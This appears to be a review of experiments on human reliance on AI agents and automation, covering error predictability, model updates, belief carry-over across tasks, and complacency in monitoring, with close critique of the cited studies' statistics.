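Teams were much worse at choosing when to mute the agent. They muted at the best time in 9% of cases, too late in 73%, and too early in 18%. The early mutes came an average of 9.8 questions too soon in a round of 20. These figures contradict Gor and colleagues' conclusion that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, because the early mutes can bring the average forward by 1.8 questions at most, and the late mutes push it back. Teams seem to have usually given a poor agent too much time, and occasionally given up on an agent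 far too soon.

Teams did better at adopting correct answers. On bonus questions, the humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, an agent picked at random was right 59.4% of the time, and the teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time. At least one human or agent started with the right answer on 81.2% of questions, so the teams nearly always adopted a right answer when a member had one, and occasionally reached one that no member had started with.

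Gor and colleagues reported rates of 1.7% for overreliance and 3.9% for underreliance in their preprint, and 1.5% and 3.7% in the version published in July 2026. They count overreliance only when a team drops a correct answer for an agent's wrong one.

The 1.7% overreliance rate is low partly because of how overreliance is defined. Teams had no answer, or no confident one, on 50.7% of questions. They then took an agent's answer 96.3% of the time, and the AI was right in 73.4% of these cases. So on roughly 13% of all questions, a team accepted a wrong answer without a confident answer of its own. Accepting was usually reasonable, because an unsure team had little else to go on. But almost none of these cases count as overreliance, since the team had no correct answer to abandon, so the 1.7% rate understates how often teams adopted agents' wrong answers.

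Agreement between sources led to both kinds of error. When one agent gave the same wrong answer as the humans, teams failed to adopt the other agent's correct answer in 64.5% of cases, according to the preprint. The published version reports 60.7% in its abstract and 57.6% in its introduction. These cases must have been rare, since teams missed so few opportunities overall. When both agents gave the same wrong answer, teams abandoned a correct answer more than 10% of the time.

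A person experienced in trivia tournaments watched the recordings and noted why teams changed their answers. Agreement between the agents accounted for 54.8% of the reasons and the humans' own knowledge for 35.0%. The agents' confidence scores accounted for 2.2%, and the choices based on them were right 52.3% of the time. Following agreement is a good rule when sources are independent, but many of the tournament's agents drew on the same few language models, so two agents could make the same mistake for the same reason.

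Teams improved as they played, picking the correct agent in 27.1% of disagreements between agents early on and 75.0% by the end. Each game had its own theme, so some of the change may reflect easier topics. Strong teams tended to rely on the agents too little and weak teams too much, while middling teams were the best calibrated, but nine teams are too few to say much about how skill affects reliance.

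People without this expertise can do much worse with a reasonably accurate agent. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time by design. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and wrong advice in 9.7%, so they rejected about 28% of the correct advice and 39% of the wrong advice. They could barely tell the two apart. They were right about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted all the advice. Overriding the same number of answers at random would have given about 60%, so their judgment about which advice to reject added roughly four percentage points.

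The researchers also compared four versions of the interface. The richer versions made people agree with the AI more often, and the increase was the same whether the AI was right or wrong. In this experiment more agreement improved accuracy, because the AI was right more often than people were when they disagreed with it. The same change would lower accuracy with an agent that was usually wrong.

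### Learning where the agent fails

If two agents are equally accurate, one can still be more useful if people can recognise its mistakes in advance, as the example of agents A and B showed. Experiments in 2019 established this with real people. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) built a game in which online workers inspected objects on an assembly line with advice from an AI called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's answer or press a button to compute the right one. Accepting a correct answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing.

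With these payoffs, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If an 80% accurate agent made its errors at random, the gains from accepting its answers would on average exactly cancel the losses. If the same agent failed only on small circles, and a worker had learned this, the worker could accept its answers on all other objects and earn an average of 3.2 cents per object.

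Bansal and colleagues had 25 workers play each version of the game. Workers scored higher when one simple rule, such as "red and square", described Marvin's errors than when the description needed two rules joined by "or". They scored lower when the objects had more visible features, which gave them more possible rules to consider. One worker played a version in which Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first concluded that it failed on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, learned to avoid those, and made another mistake on a red one. The worker made most of the wrong decisions before round 45 and played almost perfectly after that.

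Versions of the game also differed in how strictly Marvin's errors followed the rule. In some, Marvin was wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects that met the rule and right on all the others. In these versions, the share of workers who made the best choice rose towards 100%. In another version, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that met the rule and 15% of the others, and the share stayed near 50%.

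Bansal and colleagues conclude that people struggle to learn an error boundary when errors fall on both sides of it. The payoffs may also have contributed. When Marvin errs 15% of the time outside the rule, accepting its answer there earns 1 cent on average, compared with 4 cents when it never errs there. Workers who had learned the rule perfectly would therefore have lost little by computing every answer. The researchers also discarded the worst-scoring quarter of workers to remove spam, so the results probably overstate people's ability to learn.

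In *Beyond Accuracy*, workers could only accept the AI's recommendation or compute the answer themselves. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) extends the finding to a simulated battle in which people could also change the situation the AI faced. The researchers had planted failures in the AI. For example, it would stop attacking if an enemy stood in the bottom left of the map while the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood a failure like this could use their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. Knowing when the AI would fail therefore helped them prevent errors as well as avoid relying on it at those times. The paper's suggestion that a simpler, less capable AI may make a better teammate than a stronger but complicated one is plausible but unproven.

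Reliance may also depend on whether the boundary between a tool's successes and failures makes sense to people. Current AI systems can fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to surprise people and make the tool seem unpredictable, and so to reduce reliance more than errors on hard tasks would. To test this, they placed the tool's errors on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

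Errors on easy tasks did not reduce reliance significantly more than errors on hard tasks. The average bid was 23 cents after easy-task errors and 25 cents after hard-task errors, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The gap is uncertain by about two cents in either direction. This rules out a large extra reduction in reliance from easy-task errors, but the extra reduction could still be about as large as the reduction from two additional errors.

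Errors on easy tasks lowered participants' ratings of how useful AI is to them more than other errors did, but did not lower their bids significantly more. After five easy-task errors, people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid 9 cents less than people who do so at least weekly. That gap is larger than the 6-cent effect of going from one error to five. Anthis and colleagues found the gap in an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

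Anthis and colleagues' explanation for the main result is that a strange pattern of errors can still be clear. Participants saw the diagrams in order of difficulty, so they could easily notice that the tool failed on the simple ones. People rely on calculators without hesitation, although a calculator's abilities look nothing like a person's. The researchers expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks, which is consistent with the results of the Marvin game. They have not yet tested this, and *Navigating AI Errors* (2026) also notes that little research has compared different patterns of AI errors.

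### When an update moves the errors

In *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what happens when a new version replaces an agent whose error boundary people have learned. They found that a more accurate version can make the team perform worse if it introduces errors on cases where people had learned to trust the old one.

For example, suppose that under the Marvin payoffs the old version fails on small circles, which are 20% of the objects, and a worker who knows this earns 3.2 cents per object. The new version handles small circles perfectly but fails on large red squares, which are 10% of the objects, so its accuracy rises from 80% to 90%. A worker who keeps the old habits still computes the small circles unnecessarily and accepts wrong answers on the large red squares, so average earnings fall to 1.2 cents per object. The loss is temporary, because earnings rise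 to 3.6 cents once the worker learns where the new version fails.

Learning that Marvin has changed can be expensive even for someone who learns sensibly. Suppose a worker began with no idea how Marvin handled large red squares and then saw 20 correct answers on them. If the worker applies the Bayesian formula without knowing about the change, the estimated success rate falls below 80% only after five failures. Those failures cost 80 cents, as much as the 20 successes earned. A notice that Marvin had changed, and on which objects, would have saved most of that money.

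Bansal and colleagues proposed measuring an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. In the example, it is 70 out of 80, or 87.5%. Developers can add a penalty for new errors when they train the next version, though this may reduce its accuracy. The tradeoff is most worthwhile when people have had time to learn the old boundary, because moving it doesn't hurt users who never learned it.

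### Beliefs that carry over from one task to the next

Bansal and colleagues studied an agent with one job. Someone who uses a general-purpose assistant has to judge it on many kinds of task, and how it did on one task may affect how they judge it on the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* provides the main evidence on this effect. Participants in its preregistered experiment made 7,200 choices between answering a question themselves and letting a simulated AI answer it. They chose before they saw the AI's answer, so the experiment measured delegation. The researchers balanced the order of the grammar, travel and image tasks across participants.

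For every ten-point difference in how accurate people believed the AI was on one task, their starting beliefs on the next task differed by three to four points, depending on the statistical model. The effect on reliance can be calculated from the study's other estimates. Suppose two people are about to start travel planning. One has just finished the image task and correctly believes that the AI was right 90% of the time, and the other has just finished the grammar task and correctly believes that it was right 30% of the time. With the lower estimate of the carry-over, the person who did the image task starts out 18 points more optimistic and has about 1.4 times the odds of delegating, although both face the same AI at the same accuracy. The gap would be smaller in practice, because people adjusted their beliefs too little within each task.

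Once the analysis controlled for what people had come to believe about the AI on the previous task, its actual accuracy on that task did not predict their starting beliefs about the next one. Accuracy affected later expectations only by changing people's impressions, so a person who had misjudged the AI carried the misjudgment forward. Compared with grammar, people raised their expectations by about seven points when they moved to travel planning and nine points when they moved to images.

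People's general attitude to automation had a large effect on their starting belief about the AI before they had seen it do anything. Each extra point on a five-point scale of readiness to trust automation went with a starting belief roughly eight points higher, so two people who differ by two points on that scale start almost as far apart as the two travellers in the example above.

People's self-confidence also mattered. With both measures in the same model, a ten-point rise in belief about the AI multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and a ten-point rise in self-confidence multiplied them by about 0.86. The study concludes that belief in the AI was the main driver, but the two effects are close, and the uncertainty around each is wide enough that they could be equal in size. Equal effects would fit Gao and Lee's model, in which operators compare their trust in the automation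 with their confidence in themselves.

The design probably made it easier for people to correct their beliefs than it is outside the experiment. After every question, participants saw the AI's answer and the correct one, even when they had answered the question themselves. People who stop using an assistant in daily life don't get this feedback.

The grammar task also shows why delegation and adoption need separate study. Each question had two possible answers, and the AI was right 30% of the time. Someone who knew this and could see the AI's answer could choose the opposite and be right 70% of the time. People who had to decide whether to delegate before seeing the answer could use this knowledge only to keep the question for themselves.

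### Short sessions, scripted agents and small stakes

All these experiments were brief. The multitasking simulation took half an hour, Anthis and colleagues' participants watched the tool ten times, and people in the belief study had ten trials with each task. The quiz tournament ran for about two hours per session, and its teams were still improving at choosing between agents in the later rounds. Gor and colleagues point out that people who work with an agent for longer might understand it better, or might grow overconfident after a series of good results.

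Only the multitasking study gave a group a near-optimal agent, which was 99% accurate, and the study was too short for people to learn how rarely such an agent fails. The other experiments that report accuracy used agents that were between 30% and 90% accurate, so they show how people respond to agents that fail often enough to be noticed.

Scripting an agent's answers lets researchers set its accuracy exactly, so they can attribute a change in reliance to accuracy. But people can change a real agent's accuracy by rewording a request, asking for a second attempt, or telling it to check its work, and scripting removes much of this. The tournament used real agents but did not assign them randomly. Teams chose their own, and lower-scoring teams picked first, so a weak team's heavy reliance may partly reflect the better agents it could choose. The agents also ran on models such as GPT-4.1 and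 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which far stronger models have since replaced. The question writers targeted known weaknesses of AI, which may have made the agents' failures easier to anticipate than in ordinary work.

The stakes were also small, since a bad decision lost a participant a few cents or a team some points in a game. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether rewarding accuracy changes how people use an AI. Across five experiments, people who could get AI advice almost never admitted that they did not know an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. When the researchers rewarded accuracy, people asked for the advice less, overrode it more often and gave more correct answers. Experiments with low stakes may therefore overstate how willing people are to accept bad advice at work. But even with the reward, people said "I don't know" far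 less often than people who had no AI to ask.

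## Experiments that vary how consistent the agent is

Few experiments vary an agent's consistency while keeping its average accuracy the same. One comparison in Daronnat and colleagues' missile game does. A larger ball-catching experiment does not, but it shows more clearly how an agent's record affects people's response to its next suggestion.

### Two aiming agents with the same accuracy

Each of the 30 participants, most of them postgraduate students, played three 90-second rounds alone and then three with each of five agents. The agent aimed unless the participant took over the crosshair. A missile appeared every four seconds in the easy round, every two in the medium round and every second in the hard one. The order of the agents was balanced across participants, so practice should have improved results with all five about equally. After each round, participants rated from 1 to 11 how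 far they could trust the agent.

One agent, Epsilon, aimed perfectly, and the others aimed with some random scatter. Alpha and Beta also missed in a constant direction, such as above and to the right. The direction differed between participants but stayed the same for each one. Gamma and Delta had only scatter. In simulations without a person, Alpha and Gamma hit about 70% of the missiles, and Beta and Delta hit about 30%.

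The method section of the 2020 paper reverses these accuracies, giving 70% for Beta and Delta and 30% for Alpha and Gamma. Read literally, it implies that people preferred the agents that missed most. The paper's results tables mark Alpha and Gamma as the low-variance agents, and the discussion treats them as the accurate ones. Daronnat's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Factors influencing Trust, Reliance, Performance and Cognitive Workload in Human-Agent Collaboration*, also lists 70% for Alpha and Gamma in its summary of the agents, though its method chapter on this experiment repeats the mistake. The figures below use the corrected labels. The F1 score combines the share of missiles a team destroyed with the share of its shots that hit, and a perfect team scores 1.

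| Partner | Accuracy alone | Kind of error | Seconds the person steered per round | Missiles the team destroyed | F1 score | Trust (1–11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 25.1 | 64% | 0.60 | – |
| Alpha | about 70% | constant offset, low scatter | 5.3 | 82% | 0.68 | 7.8 |
| Gamma | about 70% | low scatter only | 10.6 | 72% | 0.60 | 6.3 |
| Beta | about 30% | constant offset, high scatter | 24.2 | 60% | 0.54 | 2.2 |
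| Delta | about 30% | high scatter only | 27.7 | 58% | 0.51 | 2.2 |
| Epsilon | 100% | none | 1.0 | 98% | 0.91 | 10.6 |

Alpha and Gamma were equally accurate alone, so the comparison between them is clean. With Alpha, whose misses always went the same way, people steered for half as long, reported a lower workload, and rated their trust 1.5 points higher. The differences in steering and trust were both more than 0.8 standard deviations, which is large by the usual standards for such experiments. The trust difference means that a randomly chosen rating of Alpha would be higher than one of Gamma about 72% of the time, according to Daronnat's thesis.

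People also performed better with Alpha than with Gamma. People playing alone destroyed 64% of the missiles, and each of these two agents alone destroyed roughly 70%. Teams with Gamma destroyed 72%, barely more than Gamma alone, while teams with Alpha destroyed 82%. On the F1 score, which also penalises wasted shots, people playing with Gamma did no better than people playing alone.

This is what the sum of squared bias and variance predicts. If Alpha was as accurate as Gamma despite its offset, it must have had less scatter, leaving a smaller error once a player had allowed for the offset. Daronnat and colleagues write that the offset did not affect how well the agents performed. That is hard to reconcile with equal accuracy unless the offset was very small or Alpha had less scatter than Gamma. A very small offset would not explain why Alpha's teams did ten points better.

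The researchers checked that Alpha and Gamma were equally accurate with a test that found no significant difference between them in simulation, but such a test can miss a real difference if there are too few simulated rounds. Steering time is a total, so it doesn't show whether people corrected Alpha less often or just faster. A player who knows that the crosshair always sits too high could correct nearly every shot with a quick flick and still record little steering time. The trust ratings are also ambiguous. Participants gave them after rounds that had gone better with Alpha, so the ratings may reflect the score rather than Alpha's predictability.

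In Daronnat's thesis, participants rated their agreement that the system was very unpredictable, apparently on a seven-point scale. Alpha, the agent with the constant offset, averaged 3.3 and Gamma 4.2, so participants found Alpha somewhat easier to anticipate. The thesis also gives new trust scores for the same sessions, 4.8 for Alpha and 3.6 for Gamma. It describes an eleven-point scale, but the scores appear to be on a seven-point one, and the ranking of the two agents is the same.

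The weak agents produced no such difference. People trusted Beta and Delta equally little, and steered for 24 seconds with Beta and 28 with Delta. If anything, they found Beta slightly more unpredictable (5.8 against 5.5), although Daronnat and colleagues had built it to be the more predictable of the two. Beta's shots were probably scattered too widely for people to notice their constant lean to the upper right. People reported a slightly lower workload with Beta, but the difference only just reached significance in the published paper.

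Teams with Beta or Delta did worse than the same people had done alone, even though the solo rounds always came first and gave the teams the benefit of practice. People couldn't simply ignore a bad agent, because they could override it but not remove it from the game. When it moved the crosshair to the wrong place, they had to drag the crosshair back before every shot. People playing alone moved the crosshair for only 25 of the 90 seconds, so the 28 seconds with Delta amounts to full manual control plus some time undoing the agent's work.

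*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* suggests that a simpler, more consistent and less capable AI may make the better teammate. People did better on every measure with Gamma, which was more capable but had no pattern to its faults, than with Beta, which had little capability but a consistent fault. This is only a partial test of the suggestion, since Beta had a great deal of scatter as well as its offset, but a learnable error did not make up for a 40-point gap in accuracy.

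With Epsilon, people steered for one second per round, 4% of the time they spent steering alone. This was the right decision, since Epsilon never missed and people on their own let a third of the missiles through. They still had to watch to time their shots, because only the person could fire, a rule Daronnat and colleagues adopted partly to discourage complacency. Because Epsilon never failed, there were no failures for people to overlook.

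Anthis and colleagues expected errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance most. The gap between Alpha and Gamma fits that expectation, although moving a crosshair and bidding for a diagram tool are very different tasks.

### Reading the later versions of the missile study

*Inferring Trust From Users’ Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) is a journal article on the same experiment, which the thesis also reports. All three accounts describe the same 30 people, so they count as one piece of evidence.

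The 2021 journal article corrects an important error. In 2020 the researchers reported a correlation of +0.80 between steering time and trust, which would mean that people most trusted the agents they corrected most. The averages in the table above show the reverse, and the journal article gives the correlation as −0.80. The researchers had evidently left out the minus sign, both here and in the correlation between trust and workload.

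Even with the right sign, the correlation is weaker evidence that steering measures trust than it seems. The five agents ranged from 30% to 100% accuracy, and almost any measure that distinguishes a very inaccurate agent from a perfect one will correlate with trust across that range. In a later experiment by Daronnat, where the agents were much closer in quality, the correlation between steering time and trust was only −0.25.

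Two further analyses in the journal article look unreliable. One tests the overall effects of predictability and accuracy on trust, and finds a far stronger statistical effect for predictability (F = 139) than for accuracy (F = 28). But in the article's averages, trust was 0.8 points higher for agents with a constant offset than for those without one, and 4.9 points higher for accurate agents than for inaccurate ones, so the test statistics and the averages cannot both be right.

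The other analysis predicts trust ratings from steering time, results, difficulty, age and gender, and accounts for 92% of the variation. But it also finds that gender alone accounts for 63% and age alone for 69%, although neither was really correlated with trust. These figures suggest that the regression may have left out the intercept, the constant term. Without an intercept, any quantity that is always positive appears to explain a lot, because the software compares the regression's predictions with zero instead of with the average rating. If the intercept was left out, the 92% greatly overstates how well a system could work out a person's trust from how they play, which Daronnat and colleagues hope future agents will do.

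None of this touches the comparison between Alpha and Gamma, which rests on simple averages that agree in the 2020 and 2021 papers.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

An agent can also be inconsistent by working well most of the time and then failing for a while. Daronnat tested three such failures with 24 people and a modified version of the missile game. Each faulty agent behaved normally except for one 30-second spell in every two minutes of play. The names of the failures come from research on human error:

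- In a slip, the agent's aim became so poor that it barely hit anything.
- In a lapse, the agent stopped moving altogether.
- In a mistake, the agent bounced between targets and never settled on one.

A fourth agent had no such spells, only ordinary scatter. It hit 80% of the missiles according to the chapter on this experiment and 70% according to the thesis's summary table. The three faulty agents had similar accuracy in simulations, so comparisons among them are fair. Comparing them with the fourth agent is less fair, because an agent that is idle a quarter of the time must hit fewer missiles than one that never stops.

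People steered for 10.4 seconds per round with the steady agent, 13.2 with the one that lapsed, 13.4 with the one that slipped and 15.3 with the one that made mistakes. They steered for 24.9 seconds when playing alone. They took control significantly more from the agent that made mistakes than from the one that slipped. (The chapter's introduction contradicts this, describing slips as more harmful to reliance.) Team results differed little. The highest F1 score was 0.73, with the agent that lapsed. The lowest with any agent was 0.70, with the one that made mistakes, and the difference was barely significant.

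It makes sense that lapses did the least harm, because a stationary crosshair is easy to notice and take over, whereas one that darts between targets looks busy and gets in the way. But the experiment may understate the harm lapses do. The practice agent in the tutorial was designed to stop working so that participants would learn to watch for errors. They had therefore practiced with a lapse before they began, but not with a slip or a mistake.

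People rated their trust in the steady agent at 64 on a scale that ran to about 100, and their trust in the three faulty agents at 45, 44 and 47. All three kinds of failure lowered trust by about the same amount, but how much control people took back depended on the kind of failure.

### Catching a ball with a partner whose record varies

In *How do people incorporate advice from artificial agents when making physical judgments?* (Brockbank, Wang and colleagues, 2022), 244 adults played an online game in which they tried to catch a ball launched from the edge of a circle by placing a paddle where the ball would land on the rim. On each trial, an artificial partner moved the paddle to a suggested spot. The participant left it there or shifted it with the arrow keys, then launched the ball and saw whether the paddle caught it. Each participant played 96 trials with one partner.

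The partner's suggestions were scattered around the true landing point with no constant offset. Fifty-seven people had a reliable partner, which would have caught about 80% of the balls by itself, and 67 had an unreliable one, which would have caught about 20%. Another 65 had a partner that began as badly as the unreliable one and improved every 12 trials until it matched the reliable one. The remaining 55 had a partner that got worse by the same steps.

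Brockbank and colleagues describe the scatter as a "variance" of about 10 degrees for the reliable partner and 48 for the unreliable one, but these figures must be standard deviations. With a standard deviation of 10 degrees, a partner catches 80% of the balls if the paddle reaches about 13 degrees to either side of its centre. With the same paddle and a standard deviation of 48 degrees, a partner catches 21%. If 10 and 48 were variances, the standard deviations would be 3.2 and 6.9 degrees, and a paddle that let the reliable partner catch 80% would let the unreliable one catch 44%.

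People adjust a bad partner's suggestions more because more of them need adjusting. To test whether the partner's past record also mattered, the researchers included one special trial in every block of 12. On these trials, every partner's suggestion was about 16 degrees from the landing point, which is close enough to look plausible but far enough to miss the ball unless the person moves the paddle. Because the error was the same for everyone, any difference in how people handled it had to come from what had happened on earlier trials.

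People corrected this error less often when their partner had been reliable than when it had been unreliable. When they did correct it, people with the unreliable or the improving partner moved the paddle close to the full 16 degrees, while those with the reliable or the worsening partner stopped short of that.

Players who corrected a reliable partner's suggestion by less than the full 16 degrees were not necessarily overrelying on it. Sixteen degrees is the ideal correction only for someone who knows where the ball will land, and the players had to guess. Under inverse-variance weighting, it is sensible to lean towards a partner whose suggestions usually fall within 10 degrees, even though doing so increases error on the planted trials.

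The result may also have little to do with trust. People with poor partners had to do most of the aiming themselves, so they may have become better at judging where the ball would land. Teams improved with practice, catching 56% of the balls in the first 12 trials and 83% in the last 12 across all partners. A group that played without a partner would have helped to separate skill from distrust, but Brockbank and colleagues did not include one, which they name as a gap.

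In all four groups, people's final placements erred towards the partner's suggestion, even when the partner was wrong four times in five. Judging by the reported test statistics, the average bias towards the suggestion was about twice the spread between individuals for people with the reliable partner, and about equal to that spread for people with the unreliable one.

Some of that pull is rational, since even a very noisy suggestion deserves a little weight. Some of it may come from players saving effort. The paddle starts at the suggested spot and catches anything within about 13 degrees of its centre, so a player who presses the key only until the paddle seems to cover the landing point will tend to stop on the partner's side of that point. The pull is real but probably overstates how much people believed the partner.

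### Partners that improve and partners that get worse

The improving and worsening partners had the same record over the whole session, in opposite orders. But on the planted trials, people treated the improving partner much like the unreliable one and the worsening partner much like the reliable one. Brockbank and colleagues suggest that people may give extra weight to early trials, and say this needs further study.

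The difference could arise even if people give early trials no extra weight. Suppose a person counts every past trial equally and judges the partner by its success rate so far. That average stays below an improving partner's current ability and above a worsening partner's. If the scatter changes in equal steps, this person's estimate of the success rate averages about 29% over the session for the improving partner and 56% for the worsening one, although each catches 41% of balls overall. The Bayesian formula for a fixed success rate makes the same error, because it assumes that the agent never changes. Trust that lags behind performance, as in Gao and Lee's model, would also produce the difference. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in each of them people are slow to stop relying on a partner that started well and slow to start relying on one that started badly.

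In a questionnaire at the end, participants estimated how often they had adjusted the paddle and how often they would do so in another 96 trials with the same partner. Those with the worsening partner expected to intervene more than they had so far, while those with the improving partner expected to intervene about as often, even though their partner had become as good as the reliable one. People seem to have noticed the decline but missed the improvement, or at least not concluded that they could intervene less. This is one result from one game, but if it holds more widely, someone who gave up on a tool after a poor early version would keep doing by hand what the tool can now do well.

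These results are weaker evidence about consistency than the paper's terms "reliable" and "unreliable" might suggest. No partner had an offset, so scatter alone determined how capable each one was. The people who relied less on the erratic partner may have been responding to its scatter, to its 20% success rate, or to both.

Brockbank and colleagues could have isolated the effect of variation over time by adding a partner that caught 41% of the balls throughout, the same overall rate as the improving and worsening partners. Neither this experiment nor the missile game compares an agent that is usually excellent but occasionally terrible with one that is always slightly off and has the same average performance. That comparison is closer to what people mean when they call a colleague or a program erratic. It also bears on whether people catch rare, bad failures, which experiments on attention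 have studied using automation with constant and alternating reliability.

### Whether people know about the errors

A constant error helps only if the person finds out about it. In the missile game, people had to work it out by playing. In *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration*, some operators were told the agents' reliability in advance, which helped them. Sixty teams had to detect and respond to battlefield threats in six ten-minute scenarios, using agents that failed systematically. Knowing the agents' reliability significantly affected how often operators corrected bad recommendations, as did the proportion of tasks on which the agents were unreliable. Experienced operators accepted significantly fewer bad recommendations than inexperienced ones.

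Telling people about known faults takes little effort, so the result is useful to anyone who deploys an imperfect agent. The study does not add evidence that people prefer predictable errors to random ones, because all the agents' errors followed a pattern. It also inferred trust from team performance and operators' corrections, which measure results and reliance rather than trust itself.

People need to see outcomes when nobody explains the errors. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered difficult two-option reasoning questions, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In most conditions the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Depending on the participant, the adviser argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four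 conversations. The researchers then measured how often it persuaded people in the fifth.

When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed a previously helpful adviser 67% of the time and a previously unhelpful one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no benefit from a good record. Reliance tended to start high and fall only when people saw evidence of errors. Participants in the ball game see within seconds whether the paddle was in the right place, and those in the missile game see as quickly whether the shot hit. Brockbank and colleagues therefore probably observed a best case of people adjusting to an agent's record, and people who ask an assistant about a medical symptom or a point of law may not adjust at all.

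The experiments by Jones and colleagues also separate consistency from capability, because an adviser that is always wrong has no more variance than one that is always right. With only two options, the adviser that is always wrong is also just as useful to someone who picks the opposite answer, while the adviser that is right half the time provides no information.

In the first experiment, which gave feedback, people did not treat the always-wrong adviser as a reliable sign of which answer to avoid. In the final conversation, the always-right adviser moved people's confidence about 45 points towards its answer, and the half-right adviser moved it about 30. The always-wrong adviser moved it about 11 points less than the half-right one, a difference that was not statistically significant. It therefore still drew people roughly 18 points towards its answer, even after they had been told that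 its previous four answers were wrong. The final question was the one each participant had felt least sure about, so they had little conviction to set against the adviser's arguments, and four conversations may be too few for people to conclude that an adviser is always wrong. Alpha's players had a much easier pattern to use, because they saw the size and direction of every miss dozens of times in each round and could correct it with a nudge of the crosshair.

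## Experiments on attention with steady and unsteady agents

The flawless agent in the missile game never failed, so nobody could tell whether its partners would have noticed a failure. Researchers test this in monitoring experiments by giving people automation that sometimes fails, keeping them busy with other work, and counting the failures they catch. When the automation is steady, busy people tend to look at it less, and they miss more of its failures.

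### Constant and switching reliability

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people complete four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation. Participants steered a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the system for faults. The automation detected a constant share of faults for some participants, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants with constant automation were much worse at catching the faults it missed than those with variable automation.

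*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, an earlier report (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment in which 24 people did all three tasks at once. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. The automation caught 14 of them (87.5%) at its high setting and nine (56.25%) at its low setting, leaving the person to catch two or seven. When the automation missed a fault, a gauge's pointer drifted off centre while a green "OK" light stayed on. The person had ten seconds to press a key before the fault cleared itself.

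The two groups did about equally well in the first block but differed significantly in the next eleven. After the fourth block, people with switching automation caught more than 80% of the failures, while the rate for people with constant automation stayed low. The researchers then shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes, so people had to catch all 16 faults in each block themselves. The constant group improved but still caught fewer faults than the switching group.

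Both groups had caught faults at similarly high rates when monitoring by hand, so lack of skill does not explain the difference. The switching group also did not stay vigilant by neglecting other work, since steering and fuel management did not differ significantly between the groups.

People with constant automation did about equally well whether it caught 87.5% or 56.25% of the faults, which surprised the researchers. With only six people at each level, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. People also got no sign of the faults they missed, so someone who caught 30% of the seven failures in a low-reliability block would have noticed about two, as many as a fully attentive person would see with the better automation. People who rarely check can therefore overrate a poor agent and have little reason to check more often.

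In a second experiment, monitoring was the only task. People then caught failures very efficiently, whether reliability was constant or switched. The failures were therefore easy enough to see, and constant reliability impaired monitoring only when other tasks competed for attention.

### Complacency or sensible sampling

The 1992 report explains the result with an idea from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and the view hardens if the device keeps behaving the same way. Automation whose behavior keeps changing prevents the view from settling. On this basis, the researchers predicted that the groups would perform equally at first and then diverge, and they did. But the experiment measured only detection, so it offers no direct evidence about what people believed.

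In a later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey instead give attention the central role. Complacency appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. They find it in experts as well as novices and conclude that simple practice does not remove it. In automation bias, people with an imperfect decision aid make errors of omission, such as missing a problem because the aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, such as acting on a wrong recommendation. Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap because both depend on attention, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

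The engineering psychologist Neville Moray objected that missed failures do not prove complacency. An operator watching several displays has to sample them in turn, and even one who samples them optimally will miss some failures.

The flight simulation supports this objection. Each failure was visible for ten seconds, so someone who checked the gauges every 12.5 seconds could catch at most 80% of failures, and someone who checked every 30 seconds could catch a third. Catching every failure would have taken at least 60 glances per block. With the better automation, that would have been 30 glances per failure, which a busy operator might reasonably consider too many. The researchers had also told participants to focus on steering and fuel management, but still required them to supervise the automation.

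Two results suggest that people did not check the automation as well as they could have. An operator who adjusted well to the risk would have looked more often at the automation that failed seven times per block than at the one that failed twice, but there was no sign of this. The switching group also caught far more failures without measurably hurting its other work, so the constant group could probably have looked more often with little harm to its own. The groups were too small for either result to be conclusive. The switching group also had a good reason to be more watchful, since an agent that has changed before may change again.

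Researchers could answer this question by recording how often people check the agent and comparing that with how often checking is worthwhile, since detection rates alone are not enough.

### When the failures come

The extreme case of a steady agent is one that fails only once. Molloy and Parasuraman studied monitoring for a single failure in 1996. *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid* (Sanchez, 2006) cites their work as evidence that the first failure has an unusually large effect on how people treat automation, and a 2002 study by Wickens, Helleberg and Xu as evidence against this claim. Clear results are hard to get from such experiments because each person supplies only one yes-or-no result. If 10 of 20 people in one group noticed the failure and 14 of 20 in another did, the difference could easily be chance.

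The same dissertation describes experiments by Lee and Moray in which a fault lowered trust significantly after a period of reliable operation but had little effect after a series of other faults. A person working with a steady agent may therefore miss one of its rare failures, or may notice it and lose more trust than a single failure justifies.

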